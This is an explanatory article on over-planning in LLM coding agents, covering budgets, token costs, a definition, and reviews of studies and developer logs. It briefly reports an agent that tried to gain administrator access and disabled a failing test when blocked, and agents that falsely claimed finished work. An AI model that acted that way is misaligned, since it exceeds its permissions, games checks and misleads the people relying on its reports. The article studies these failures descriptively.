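# Over-planning in LLM agents: runs that spend their budget on plans and never implement

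## Agents, plans and budgets

Over-planning occurs when an AI agent with a limited budget spends so much of it on reading, reasoning and refining a plan that too little remains to carry the plan out. In the extreme case, called analysis paralysis, the run ends with a thorough plan and nothing built. The problem is easiest to see in software work, where the agent must fix a bug or write a feature and running the code shows whether it succeeded.

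One explanation for over-planning borrows Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In this view, the agent tries to make its plan look complete instead of producing a working result. Judging this explanation, or predicting how a budget limit would affect over-planning, requires knowing how an agent moves from one step to the next, where it keeps its plan, how much of the budget each step uses, and what happens when the budget runs out.

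### The loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools (commands for reading a file, changing it or running a program), carries out the chosen action, keeps the history and enforces the limits. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses and finds that seven use this plain loop as their main structure. In those seven, the loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when a budget runs out.

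Anthropic's developer documentation page *agent loop* gives an example run that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The run takes four turns, where a turn is one model response plus any tool calls it contains. On the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a short text reply. Because that reply contains no tool call, the harness ends the run.

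Planning here means any reasoning, reading or plan-writing that makes none of the changes the task asks for. The first two turns of the example are therefore planning, even though they produced no written plan. The edit on the third turn is implementation. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. On a bigger job, the model would probably follow its reading with a step in which it writes a plan to a file, listing the suspected cause, the files to change and the order in which to change them. If it had done that here and then spent another turn improving the plan, a cap of four turns, which was enough for the original run, would have ended the run before the model fixed the bug.

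A run can also end with only a plan while budget remains. A reply without a tool call ends the run, so a model that writes out its plan as an ordinary answer, without calling a tool in the same reply, stops there. Someone has to send another message before the agent changes any code.

A run's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and results, and most of what researchers know about agent behaviour comes from reading trajectories in bulk. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected trajectories from eight models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5.2, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public code repositories. In one 31-turn run that they follow closely, the agent reasoned about the issue on the first turn, was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the bug by the tenth, ran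 tests on the 23rd and 28th, and summarised its fix on the last.

The same researchers sorted the turns in all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs by what the agent was doing. Setup, which includes the initial planning, took 10 per cent of turns, exploring the code took 30 per cent, and the fix itself took a third. The rest went to testing and tidying up. Setup also includes chores such as preparing the environment, so the combined 40 per cent for setup and exploration is not all planning. Still, agents ordinarily spend a large share of a run reading and thinking before and around the edit, and this alone does not show that the run has gone wrong.

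### Where the plan is kept

A plan can be in several places, and some of them are hard to inspect. The least visible is the model's hidden reasoning, which it generates before its visible reply. As *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) explains in its notes on measurement, OpenAI and Anthropic charge for this text in their closed models but do not show it to users. The log of such a run may therefore contain too little text to explain a large bill. Harnesses often let users set how much the model reasons. Anthropic's setting is called "effort", and lower levels use fewer tokens per turn.

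Other plans are recorded as actions in the trajectory. OpenHands, one of the harnesses in Rombaut's comparison, gives the model a "think" tool that only logs a piece of reasoning. An agent can also write its plan to a file or keep a to-do list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has tools for creating and updating entries on such a list. Ticking off an entry counts as an action like any other, but it doesn't change the code.

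Some harnesses separate planning from implementation. Aider has an "architect" mode in which one model writes the plan and a second turns it into edits. OpenCode has a planning agent that lacks the editing tools for most files but can still use the command line. Cline has a planning mode and an acting mode, each with its own choice of model, and the model switches modes by calling a tool. This matters for over-planning because the model doing the planning also decides when to stop. AutoCodeRover instead limits its search phase to read-only tools and at most 15 rounds, after which a separate phase without search tools has to produce the code change.

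### Tokens, and why late turns cost more

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Providers charge by the token, and charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input).

A language model keeps no memory between calls. For the agent to know on turn ten what it read on turn two, the harness has to send the whole history again, and it does so on every turn. If the opening instructions take *P* tokens and each turn adds *d* more (the model's own output plus the results of its tools), then the input on turn *n* is *P* + (*n* − 1)*d*, and the total over *N* turns is

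*NP* + *d* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

The input to each turn grows linearly, so the running total grows with the square of the number of turns. For example, if a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds 3,000 more, ten turns consume 235,000 input tokens and forty turns consume 2.74 million, nearly twelve times as many. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) makes the same point about single-agent runs. Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential, which overstates it.

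Caching reduces the cost of re-reading. When the beginning of the input is the same as last time, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for that part. When Bai and colleagues did their study, a million GPT-5 tokens cost $1.25 as fresh input, $0.125 as cached input and $10 as output, so one written token cost as much as 80 re-read ones. Even so, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs because there was so much of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares coding agents on bugs that need changes in several separate places, reports that cached re-reading made up 96 per cent of input volume.

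Text that an agent reads while planning adds to the cost of every later turn. If an agent reads 20,000 tokens of source code on the third turn of a 40-turn run, that text goes back to the model on each of the 37 turns that follow, for a total of 740,000 tokens. At the GPT-5 prices above, with perfect caching, this costs about as much as 92,000 fresh tokens. Part of the cost of a long planning phase therefore comes during implementation, and an agent that counts only what it has spent so far will overestimate its remaining budget.

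An agent can slow the growth of its history by handing some of its reading to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own history that returns only a summary of its conclusions. When the history nears the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, many harnesses compact the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way. A plan that exists only in the conversation could presumably be lost too, which is a reason to keep it in a file. The simplest harness in Rombaut's set, mini-swe-agent, does no compacting and crashes when the window overflows.

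### Four kinds of limit

By default, the loop runs until the model finishes. To limit spending, operators set a budget cap, and the harness ends the run when it reaches that cap. The cap can be in tokens, turns, money or time, and the choice greatly affects how much of it a long planning phase uses.

A cap on turns counts twenty minutes of reasoning the same as a one-line command, so an agent can plan at length in a few turns without coming near the cap. A cap on tokens usually counts re-read history at full weight. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for spending limits in its agent software, gives an example limit of 100,000 input and output tokens combined for the whole run. With the round numbers above, the sixth turn would cross it. A cap on money discounts cached text and is closest to what the operator cares about, but it works only if the harness has price data. In Docker's software,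 a model without price data adds nothing to the total, and the harness can only warn about it. Time is the least precise of the four, since slow tests use it up as readily as slow thinking. Docker counts only the time during which agents are working, so that a budget does not expire while the user is away.

Anthropic and Docker both check spending limits only between steps. The response that crosses Anthropic's spending cap still completes and is billed, and a Docker run can exceed its limit by the turn already in progress. In both systems, sub-agents share the run's budget. Docker explains that if each sub-agent had its own budget, a run could multiply its spending by starting more of them.

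Harnesses differ in what they do when a run reaches its limit. Most often the run ends. Anthropic's harness returns an error that names the limit and gives no final reply. Docker's money, token and time limits also end the run, and the user has to edit the configuration to raise them, but its separate cap on iterations brings up an offer to continue. A benchmark runner can instead pause the conversation when the money is gone, collect the code changes made so far and submit them for grading. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, gives its sub-agents one last turn to produce an answer when their deadline expires.

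A harness can enforce a budget cap without telling the model how much remains, in which case the agent learns of the cap only when it is cut off. Telling it may not be enough either, because models can be poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect each task and, before starting, estimate how many tokens they would need. The estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best), and every model guessed too low. Repeat runs by the same model on the same task also differed, with the most expensive typically costing about twice as much as the cheapest, so a cap that is ample for one attempt can be too low for the next.

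### Why an unfinished run scores nothing

Benchmarks for coding agents mostly grade the final code rather than the process that produced it. In the SWE-bench family, which includes SWE-bench Verified, the grader applies the agent's changes to the repository and runs a set of tests. The task counts as solved only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. An agent that understands the bug and describes the right fix, but runs out of budget before editing any code, scores zero because the broken tests still fail. An agent that did nothing would get the same score.

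Hitting a budget cap does not itself cause a zero score. Docker's evaluation tool records a budget stop as information and leaves the pass or fail verdict unchanged, so an agent that had already finished the work can still pass. Some tasks also give partial credit, for instance when graders mark a report against a list of criteria, and a good outline may earn some of it. In everyday use, a stopped run can still be useful because some tools, such as Anthropic's harness, let the user resume a session with the files read and the analysis intact. The user has to pay for that continuation, however, and an automatic grader never continues a run.

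### Outcome and proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the outcome somebody wants. The manager of a call centre wants callers' problems solved, which is hard to observe, so she tracks average call length, which the telephone system already records. At first this is a decent proxy, since clerks who know the answers finish calls quickly. Then she ties bonuses to it, and clerks find that the fastest way to end a call is to hang up. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

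For a coding agent, the outcome is working code. Files read, to-do items completed, a confident closing message and even submission are proxies for it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports on 1,750 trajectories from four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its trials, but an external check found that it had solved the task in 44 per cent of them.

The relevant proxy for over-planning is planning completeness, meaning how finished, detailed and thorough a plan looks to the agent or to whoever grades it. Unlike with the call-centre figure, nobody needs to have set it as a target. Whether agents actually pursue it, and in which variant of Goodhart's law, is an empirical question. The loop always lets an agent raise planning completeness by writing more text, without changing code or running tests.

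## What counts as over-planning

An agent can always add another turn of planning, so a definition has to separate the turns that were worth having from those that cost the agent the task. A run fails by over-planning when all three of these conditions hold:

1. The budget was enough to implement the task.
2. Planning used so much of the budget that implementation became impossible, or implementation never began.
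3. Stopping the planning earlier would have had a better expected result.

Let *B* be the budget cap, *c* the amount needed for implementation once the agent knows what to do, and *s* the amount the agent used for planning. The budget was enough if *c* ≤ *B*, and planning made implementation impossible if *s* > *B* − *c*. In the auth.ts example under a cap of four turns, *c* is one turn, so *s* can be at most three if the agent is to implement the change.

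In practice, *c* varies between repeat runs and rises with the amount the agent has read. Whether a budget was "enough" therefore depends on how often the agent finishes within it.

Dropping any of the three conditions would include runs that failed for other reasons or did not fail at all. If the auth.ts run had been capped at two turns, the cap would have caused the failure. An agent that reads for 30 turns of a 40-turn budget and then fixes the bug in eight may have wasted money, but planning did not stop it from finishing. Suppose instead that a bug takes 35 turns of reading to understand and ten to fix, again with a cap of 40. The fix alone would fit in the budget, and the reading left too few turns for it, but an agent that stopped reading earlier would have been editing without understanding the bug.

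If the grader gives no partial credit, stopping planning earlier can help only if the budget was enough to finish the task, so the last condition implies the first. The two are still worth keeping separate, because anyone can easily check the budget against what successful runs on the same task used, but checking whether stopping earlier would have been better takes an experiment.

### Testing whether an earlier stop was better

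The run in which the agent stopped earlier never happened, so no reader can find it in the trajectory. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured something close to it. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, rebuilt the state of the repository after a given step, gave the agent its own history up to that step and let it carry on with the steps it had left. They did this at least eight times for each step they tested. The share of continuations that solved the task estimates what they call the prefix value of that step,

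*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(success | history *h*ₜ, remaining budget *B* − *t*).

Over a failed run, this value falls from the task's usual pass rate to zero, and the largest drop shows where the agent hurt its chances of passing the most.

The researchers' main agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with a cap of 100 steps and its hidden reasoning switched off. In 35 of its 47 failed runs, the largest drop in success rate came at or before the first edit. The researchers read four trajectories closely and found that the decisive step was usually one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. In a matplotlib bug, a file search on the sixth step turned the agent towards the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. These runs mostly went wrong during planning, but that doesn't mean the agent planned for too long.

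One of the study's controls helps to tell whether an agent was short of budget or had the wrong idea. The researchers reran some continuations with the full 100 steps instead of only the steps remaining. If success comes back, the agent was short of budget; otherwise it had the wrong idea. In six of the ten 27B runs tested this way, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, it moved later in all ten runs, and 58 per cent of that model's ordinary continuations ran out of steps. The weaker agent was evidently short of budget much more often, though slow editing, like long planning, can use up steps.

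Even this does not quite test over-planning, because the agent can keep planning in the continuations. A direct test would instruct the agent to start editing at once in half of them and compare the two halves.

Reading the transcript is a poor way to find where a run went wrong. Shen and colleagues asked four frontier models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of success dropped most. The two newest judges, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A confident remark that an agent "should have stopped planning here" is therefore weak evidence, whether a person or a model makes it. There may be no single step to point to, since in 30 of the 47 failed runs the chance of success fell gradually over many steps.

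### "Analysis paralysis" before agents

In 1928, the Reverend C. Leslie Glenn told a convention of the Episcopal Church that religious life in the colleges was at risk of "paralysis by analysis". Management writers adopted the phrase in the 1950s and 1960s, among them H. Igor Ansoff in *Corporate Strategy* (1965). In software development, it came to describe projects that spend so long gathering requirements and drawing up designs that they produce little working software. Agile methods aim to prevent this by having teams deliver working software in short cycles.

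When people say that someone is over-planning, they usually imply a cause, such as fear of choosing wrongly or hope of finding a slightly better option. An agent's trajectory shows the delay but not the reason for it, so for agents the term can only describe a pattern of behavior.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking in agents as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. It describes three forms, based on SWE-bench Verified trajectories from 19 models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In analysis paralysis, the agent writes increasingly elaborate plans and mostly never executes them. In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent actions in one step without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In premature disengagement, it ends the task because it predicts an outcome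 it has not checked.

Overthinking in this sense only partly overlaps with over-planning. Cuadron and colleagues say that an agent would suffer from it even with an unlimited budget, whereas over-planning exists only relative to a budget. Their measure, a 0-to-10 score from a judge model, also concerns the agent's contact with the environment. Reading a file counts as contact, so an agent that opens one file after another until its budget runs out could presumably get a low overthinking score and still have over-planned.

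### Failures that look similar

Many runs exhaust their budget and produce nothing for reasons other than over-planning. One common reason is that the agent keeps trying something that cannot work. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on a bug in sqlparse, a Python library whose source folder had been made read-only. Within five steps the agent had seen enough to know that only someone with higher privileges could help. It kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its 80 steps ran out. The paper calls this over-persistence. Across eight models, in the tasks that needed outside help, 98.6 per cent of runs collected enough evidence to know they needed it, and 33.5 per cent exhausted their budget anyway.

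*OdysseyArena* (2026) reports similar behavior in a different setting. In 13 of 47 failed runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. The paper attributes only two of the 47 failures to an inability to plan.

Implementation can also use up the budget. In one case from *R³-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which one budget has to cover several problems, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems. It spent five writing and rewriting a program for one problem, three repairing file and compilation errors, one getting a version that compiled, and the last on a test. It solved nothing, though a better allocation would have solved four. The final score alone would not distinguish this run from one that spent all ten actions planning.

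Over-planning is hardest to distinguish from long reading that the task requires. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tests agents on jobs that span several devices, where the agent may have to find a fact on one machine before it can update a file on another. Of the runs that exhausted their budget, 44.6 per cent failed while still trying to get the required information, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the share was 60 per cent. Those agents never reached the implementation, but starting it without the information would have been pointless. They may have searched badly, but that is a different fault from over-planning.

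One set of failures can include both over-planning and difficulty with unfamiliar tools. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write code for scientific imaging, such as reconstructing a picture of a black hole from radio data. In 28.2 per cent of the classified failures, the agent used up its attempts without producing a working module. The pattern depended mostly on the software libraries involved. On tasks with unusual packages, agents spent their attempts learning how the package worked, and one run spent all ten rounds on diagnostic scripts. But two models, Kimi-k2.5 and GLM-5, also spent entire turns on what the researchers call unproductive deliberation and ran out of tokens before writing anything they could run. Only the deliberation failures look like over-planning, but the 28.2 per cent figure includes both kinds.

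The opposite error is to stop looking too soon. In *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing software documentation, agents often found one plausible page to edit and began drafting before they had reached the decisive evidence. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts models in charge of a simulated company's finances. GPT-5.4 explored the situation at the start, then stopped analyzing and took no action until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B ran forecasts month after month but put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Qwen's run comes close to analysis paralysis, and it did no better than GPT-5.4's. But Qwen's opening plan was optimistic and it had not checked the company's records, so a wrong belief might explain the delay as well as too much analysis does.

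An agent may also claim success without having done the work. In *My AI Agent Spent $5.84 and Did Nothing*, a developer writing as Beni describes a run by MissionControl, a homemade system that passes coding tasks from chat messages to Claude Code. Task 19 was to build a dashboard. After nearly 15 minutes and $5.84, the agent reported that it had built and pushed the dashboard, but its branch was empty. The previous task had built the same dashboard, and the harness had restored that session's history, so the agent mistook the earlier work for work on Task 19.

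Beni says the agent made a single pass over the old session and ran no tools. That is hard to reconcile with the billing record, which lists 7.66 million cached input tokens. This is far more than the model can take in at once, so the total must come from many calls, perhaps including some by a sub-agent. Whatever those calls did, the false report distinguishes this failure.

Two more cases are easier to rule out. If the agent in the auth.ts example had passed all its tests on the third turn and then spent ten more turns re-reading its fix, it would have wasted money, but the grader would still pass the code. In other tasks, the plan is the required output. One track of *Imaging-101* requires the model to write two documents, one on the method and one on the structure of the code, which experts judge against a reference. A run on that track that ends with a good plan and no code has succeeded.

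### Two developers' logs

Most descriptions of pure over-planning are anecdotes from developers about their own agents. Two of them show how much a log must contain before we can apply the definition to it.

#### MissionControl

*Our Agent's #1 Failure Mode*, which Beni published on 27 March 2026 after a week of using MissionControl, reports results for its first 33 tasks. Ten failed because of infrastructure, two were cancelled, one timed out and one hit a quirk of the command-line tool. Of the 19 real attempts left, 12 succeeded. Five of the seven that failed (tasks 20, 23, 25, 27 and 29) ended with the status "no commits produced", meaning no code changes were saved to the project's Git history. All five were requests to build a new application on a $2 budget with Claude Opus, and together they cost $8.88. According to Beni, the agent read everything, planned, planned more and ran out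 of money before writing code.

*Error!! Failed Successfully*, which Beni posted the day before, describes task 23, a travel-planning app. On the third attempt the agent worked for nine minutes and 49 turns, spent $1.56 and committed 21 files with 7,466 lines of code. The app was already online and working when a notification arrived that the task had failed for lack of commits. MissionControl's check had compared the branch with the wrong reference point and counted zero commits. The next day's post nevertheless lists task 23 among the five runs with "Not a single line committed".

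So at most four of the five can be what Beni says they are, and the evidence for those four depends on the same check. After the mistake over task 23, Beni made four changes to the agent's instructions, but none of them corrected the comparison.

Even a correct count of zero commits would be weak evidence of over-planning, because the agent might have written most of an application and not yet committed it when the check ran. Beni describes the agent's old habit as planning everything, building everything and committing once at the end. An agent with that habit that ran out of money while building would also have no commits.

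The costs raise a further doubt. Claude Code lets the response that crosses a spending cap finish, so if it enforced the $2 cap, five runs that hit the cap should have cost at least $10 in total. They cost $8.88, so at least one stopped before spending $2. Beni says that the runs hit either the budget or the turn limit, which would account for this, but an agent can reach a turn limit by building as well as by reading. The post has no trajectories or breakdown of turns or tokens to show whether the runs were building or reading. Its totals are also inconsistent, with 19 real attempts in one place and 21 where it splits them by model.

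In the first attempt at task 23, the process ran for 18 minutes, stopped producing output and never exited properly. Beni concludes that the model "spent its entire budget thinking", but the record doesn't establish this, because a program that had hung would have left the same one.

The log gives little evidence that these five runs meet the three conditions. The budget for task 23 was clearly enough, because the agent built the app for $1.56, but this also means that planning did not prevent the work. For the other four, nothing shows that $2 was enough, that planning took most of it, or that an earlier start would have helped. Beni also treated the question as open, and doubled the budgets to see whether such failures would turn into completed tasks. Over-planning is still a plausible explanation for some of those runs, and they are worth replaying, but the log does not establish it in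 any of the five.

#### Four cycles of planning one call

The other log comes from chunxiaoxx's post *My Agent Spent 4 Cycles Writing Plans. Zero Cycles Executing*. The agent runs continuously on a platform where agents can post paid jobs and publish articles. In four consecutive cycles, numbered 78614 to 78617, it wrote that it should stop planning and act, planned to call a function that lists the open jobs, noted that it had not made the call, and planned again to make it. According to the post, the function was available the whole time.

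This is closer to the pattern in the definition, because the record includes the planning itself and the agent restates the same intention in new words each cycle. One call uses few resources, so the budget was very probably enough, and making the call in the first cycle would hardly have been worse than not making it in any of the four. But the post doesn't include a budget, and no cap ended the run. The missing call would also only have read a list, which is still planning under the definition. Implementation would have been the job posting or the article that was supposed to follow.

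The post is also weak evidence for other reasons. It opens as though a human operator were writing, but according to a note at the end, the agent generated it autonomously. The four entries are "lightly compressed", and the author picked them because they looped. If the numbering starts at one, they are four cycles out of more than 78,000. The agent also resumed work and published something, so over a longer period the run would count as a delay. The post is a useful illustration of analysis paralysis, but it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

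### Classifying a trajectory

The following checks, in order, go from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Establish what the task asked for. If the deliverable was a plan, then writing the plan was implementation, and the question is whether the plan was good.
2. Inspect the result itself. Open the files, run the tests and look for changes the agent made but did not commit. A commit count, a status message or the agent's own closing report will not do. If the work is there and passes, the run did not fail by over-planning, however long the agent planned.
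3. Find out what ended the run. It may have been a cap, a final reply without a tool call, a crash, a timeout or a hang. If the process went silent and left no trajectory, leave the run unclassified.
4. Divide the spending between planning, implementation and checking after the work was done, in the same unit as the cap. If most of it went on edits, failed commands or repeated attempts, look for a debugging problem or over-persistence.
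5. Look at other runs of the same model on the same task, with the same harness and cap. If none of them succeeds, the cap may be too low or the task too hard for the model. Shen and colleagues found that 28 of their 150 tasks defeated the 27B agent in all eight attempts.
6. Read what the planning turns added. New facts that the solution needs point to a hard task. The same files again, or the same plan in different words, point to over-planning.
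7. Replay the run from one or more earlier points, telling the agent in some of the replays to start implementing at once. If those replays succeed more often than the ones left alone, call it over-planning, and if the original run never made an implementing action, call it analysis paralysis. Without replays, the most a reader can record is suspected over-planning.

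## What studies of agent runs have measured

Most large studies of agent runs analyze finished trajectories because replays are expensive. They report how agents divide their steps, how many tokens were unnecessary, how much longer failed runs are than successful ones, and how often runs hit a limit. These figures are relevant to over-planning, but none measures how often it happens.

### The overthinking score

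In February 2025, Cuadron and colleagues published the first large measurement of the problem, using models that have since been replaced by newer ones. They ran the models on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and give it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. A score of 3 or less means the agent kept interacting with its environment, and a score of 8 or more means it relied entirely on its own reasoning. The judge did not know whether a run had solved its task. They say they kept the word "overthinking" out of the instructions so that the judge would not apply its own definition, but the word appears in the name of the answer field. They report 4,018 trajectories in the abstract but 3,908 in the results section, and they mention 19 models but list 17.

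Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, averaged 3.5, against 2.2 for the others. That is a factor of 1.6, though the introduction describes the gap as nearly threefold. Each extra point was associated with a solve rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others. The line for the non-reasoning models is probably based on only six data points, since the reported fit (R² = 0.839) gives the reported p-value (0.010) at that sample size.

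The researchers then used the score to choose between attempts. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1 per cent of the tasks at high reasoning effort, for $1,400, and 21.0 per cent at low effort, for $400. When they ran it twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3 per cent for $800. With three attempts it solved 30.3 per cent for $1,200, slightly more than at high effort and for less money. Picking one of two attempts at random would solve about 21 per cent, so the score helps identify which attempt worked. The saving is probably a little smaller than these figures suggest, since $800 is exactly twice the cost of one low-effort pass and so seems to exclude the cost of running the judge.

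The score is a seriously flawed measure of over-planning because it combines analysis paralysis with rogue actions and premature disengagement. The judge's instructions assign a 10 both to an agent that announces a fix it never applied and ends the run, and to one that theorizes endlessly without trying anything. An agent that repeatedly applies the same failing fix gets a 0, as long as it waits for the result each time. We therefore cannot tell from a model's average score how many of its runs ended in analysis paralysis, and part of that average reflects the opposite fault of stopping too soon.

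The correlation between overthinking and failure could also have other causes. In the two model families where the researchers compared sizes, smaller models had higher overthinking scores, so weaker models may both overthink more and fail more. The harness also affected the results. When o1 called tools through its built-in interface instead of writing the calls out as text, its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its solve rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 per cent. Some of what the judge scored as overthinking was therefore probably trouble with the format of tool calls.

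OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge scored only its visible actions. Low effort produced a higher overthinking score than high effort (2.77 against 2.43), the reverse of what we would expect if more reasoning meant more overthinking. Cuadron and colleagues put this gap at 35 per cent, though the two averages are only 14 per cent apart. To check the judge, four experts scored just 20 trajectories by hand, about one in 200, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's. That is decent evidence that the judge and the experts were scoring the same thing in those 20 runs, but the sample is too small to show that the judge handles each of the three patterns correctly.

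### How agents divide their steps

Later studies mostly count actions. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 runs by 117 models on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of repository tasks. They wrote a program that sorts every tool call into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing, without using the model's reasoning. On a sample of 500 actions, its labels matched the consensus of six frontier models 82.4 per cent of the time.

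One of their comparisons keeps the model and the harness fixed and changes only the reasoning effort. These are the averages for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks:

| Reasoning effort | Actions per run | Share reading files | Share changing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.3 | 23.2% | 19.9% |
| Medium | 35.5 | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| High | 39.8 | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| Extra high | 54.4 | 25.2% | 15.4% |

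Multiplying the columns gives roughly six file changes per run at low effort and eight at extra high, while total actions rise by 23. More than half of the additional actions were exploring and reading. Some of this came after the last edit, as the share of runs in which the agent then inspected its changes rose from 12.7 to 66.8 per cent. Higher effort therefore adds much more reading and checking but only a little more editing. This is a shift towards planning, but it doesn't mean that the extra planning was wasted.

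Newer models also show no steady trend in either direction. In a plain harness, Claude Opus 4.6 took 47.2 actions per run, Opus 4.8 took 33.2 and Opus 5 took 47.6. OpenAI's models went from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and solved almost the same share of tasks. In every pair, the agents differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, so an agent's solve rate is a poor guide to how much of its run it spends planning.

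The timing of the first edit is more informative about over-planning than the mix of actions. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. In runs that produced a correct fix, the median first edit came at step 9 for GPT-6 Luna and step 30 for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, and at step 45 for Laguna-XS.2 on a version of the benchmark with several programming languages. Qwen3-Coder's solved runs typically ended around step 48, so most of a normal successful run came before the agent changed any code. In 82 per cent of the Qwen3-Coder runs that reached a correct fix, the first edit was already correct. An agent can therefore read for 30 steps of a 100-step budget and still get a good result, though the data don't show whether it would have done as well after 20.

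The larger waste in these runs came after the agent's first correct version. In the study's main settings, 35 to 60 per cent of the steps in a typical solved run came after that point, and most of them were tests and other checks. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent then broke it and finished with a version that failed.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) measures the same habit from the point where the agent's own tests first pass, which the agent can see. Using mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B reached that point in 60 per cent of its runs and then ran 18 more commands. In at least 80 per cent of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had. Work after that point made up 27 per cent of the cost of all runs.

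An operator trying to cut spending might therefore save as much at the end of a run as in the planning phase. But Cim and colleagues' timings cover only runs that reached a correct fix at some point, so they exclude any run that read files until it hit the cap and never edited anything.

### Tokens that change nothing

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of agents' output is unnecessary. A judge model marked removable passages in runs by six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on customer service, coding and general tool-use tasks. It looked for four patterns: repeating something already in the context (for example, restating the same plan before each step), fetching the same information twice, padding, and detours. A detour is exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. The judge marked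 about 18 per cent of output tokens as removable, and detours made up most of this waste for almost every model. On more than 45 per cent of tasks, one agent's waste exceeded the total output of another agent that solved the same task.

The researchers then tested whether the model needed the marked text. They used Kimi-K3, an open model whose reasoning is fully visible, and had a judge delete repetition and padding from its reasoning at each turn before it acted. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41 per cent of the reasoning and the solve rate barely changed, from 89.0 to 89.5 per cent. On MCP-Atlas, a test of general tool use, it removed 46 per cent and the rate fell slightly, from 65.0 to 62.3 per cent. Deleting all of the reasoning lowered the two rates to 73.0 and 56.0 per cent.

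The one exception came when the researchers deleted the marked text from only the opening turn of MCP-Atlas runs and let the agent continue. The solve rate fell from 75.3 to 65.6 per cent, with nine tasks going from solved to unsolved and none the other way. Agents normally lay out their approach in the opening turn, so text that looks redundant there may still help steer the run.

They also varied Kimi-K3's reasoning effort on the same tasks. Raising it from low to high increased the success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 per cent, but raising it from high to maximum brought no measurable further gain. Of the extra tokens used at maximum effort, 81 per cent went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same, and only 12 per cent went to tasks that the model had failed at high effort and now solved. On tasks the model solved at both settings, maximum effort cost 1.62 times as much as high effort. This is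 the clearest measurement of extra effort that does not raise the success rate, although it covers only one model, and the judge still classed two-thirds of the reasoning at maximum effort as useful work.

In most settings, the wasted share of Kimi-K3's reasoning was highest early in the run, when planning usually happens. More reasoning effort generally went with fewer detours but more repetition. Failed runs generally contained more waste in their visible replies and tool calls, but in Kimi-K3's reasoning, successful runs contained more.

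The method probably also misses some over-planning. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents kept retrying installations that could no longer work and produced far more output. Measured waste still fell, because the judge rated many of the individual retries as reasonable. For the same reason, the judge might not count it as waste when an agent refines a plan ten times and each change looks sensible.

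### Whether failed runs are longer

Several studies report that failed runs are longer than successful ones, but this isn't reliable evidence that agents fail by dithering, because agents both take more steps and fail more often on hard tasks. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with models ranging from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

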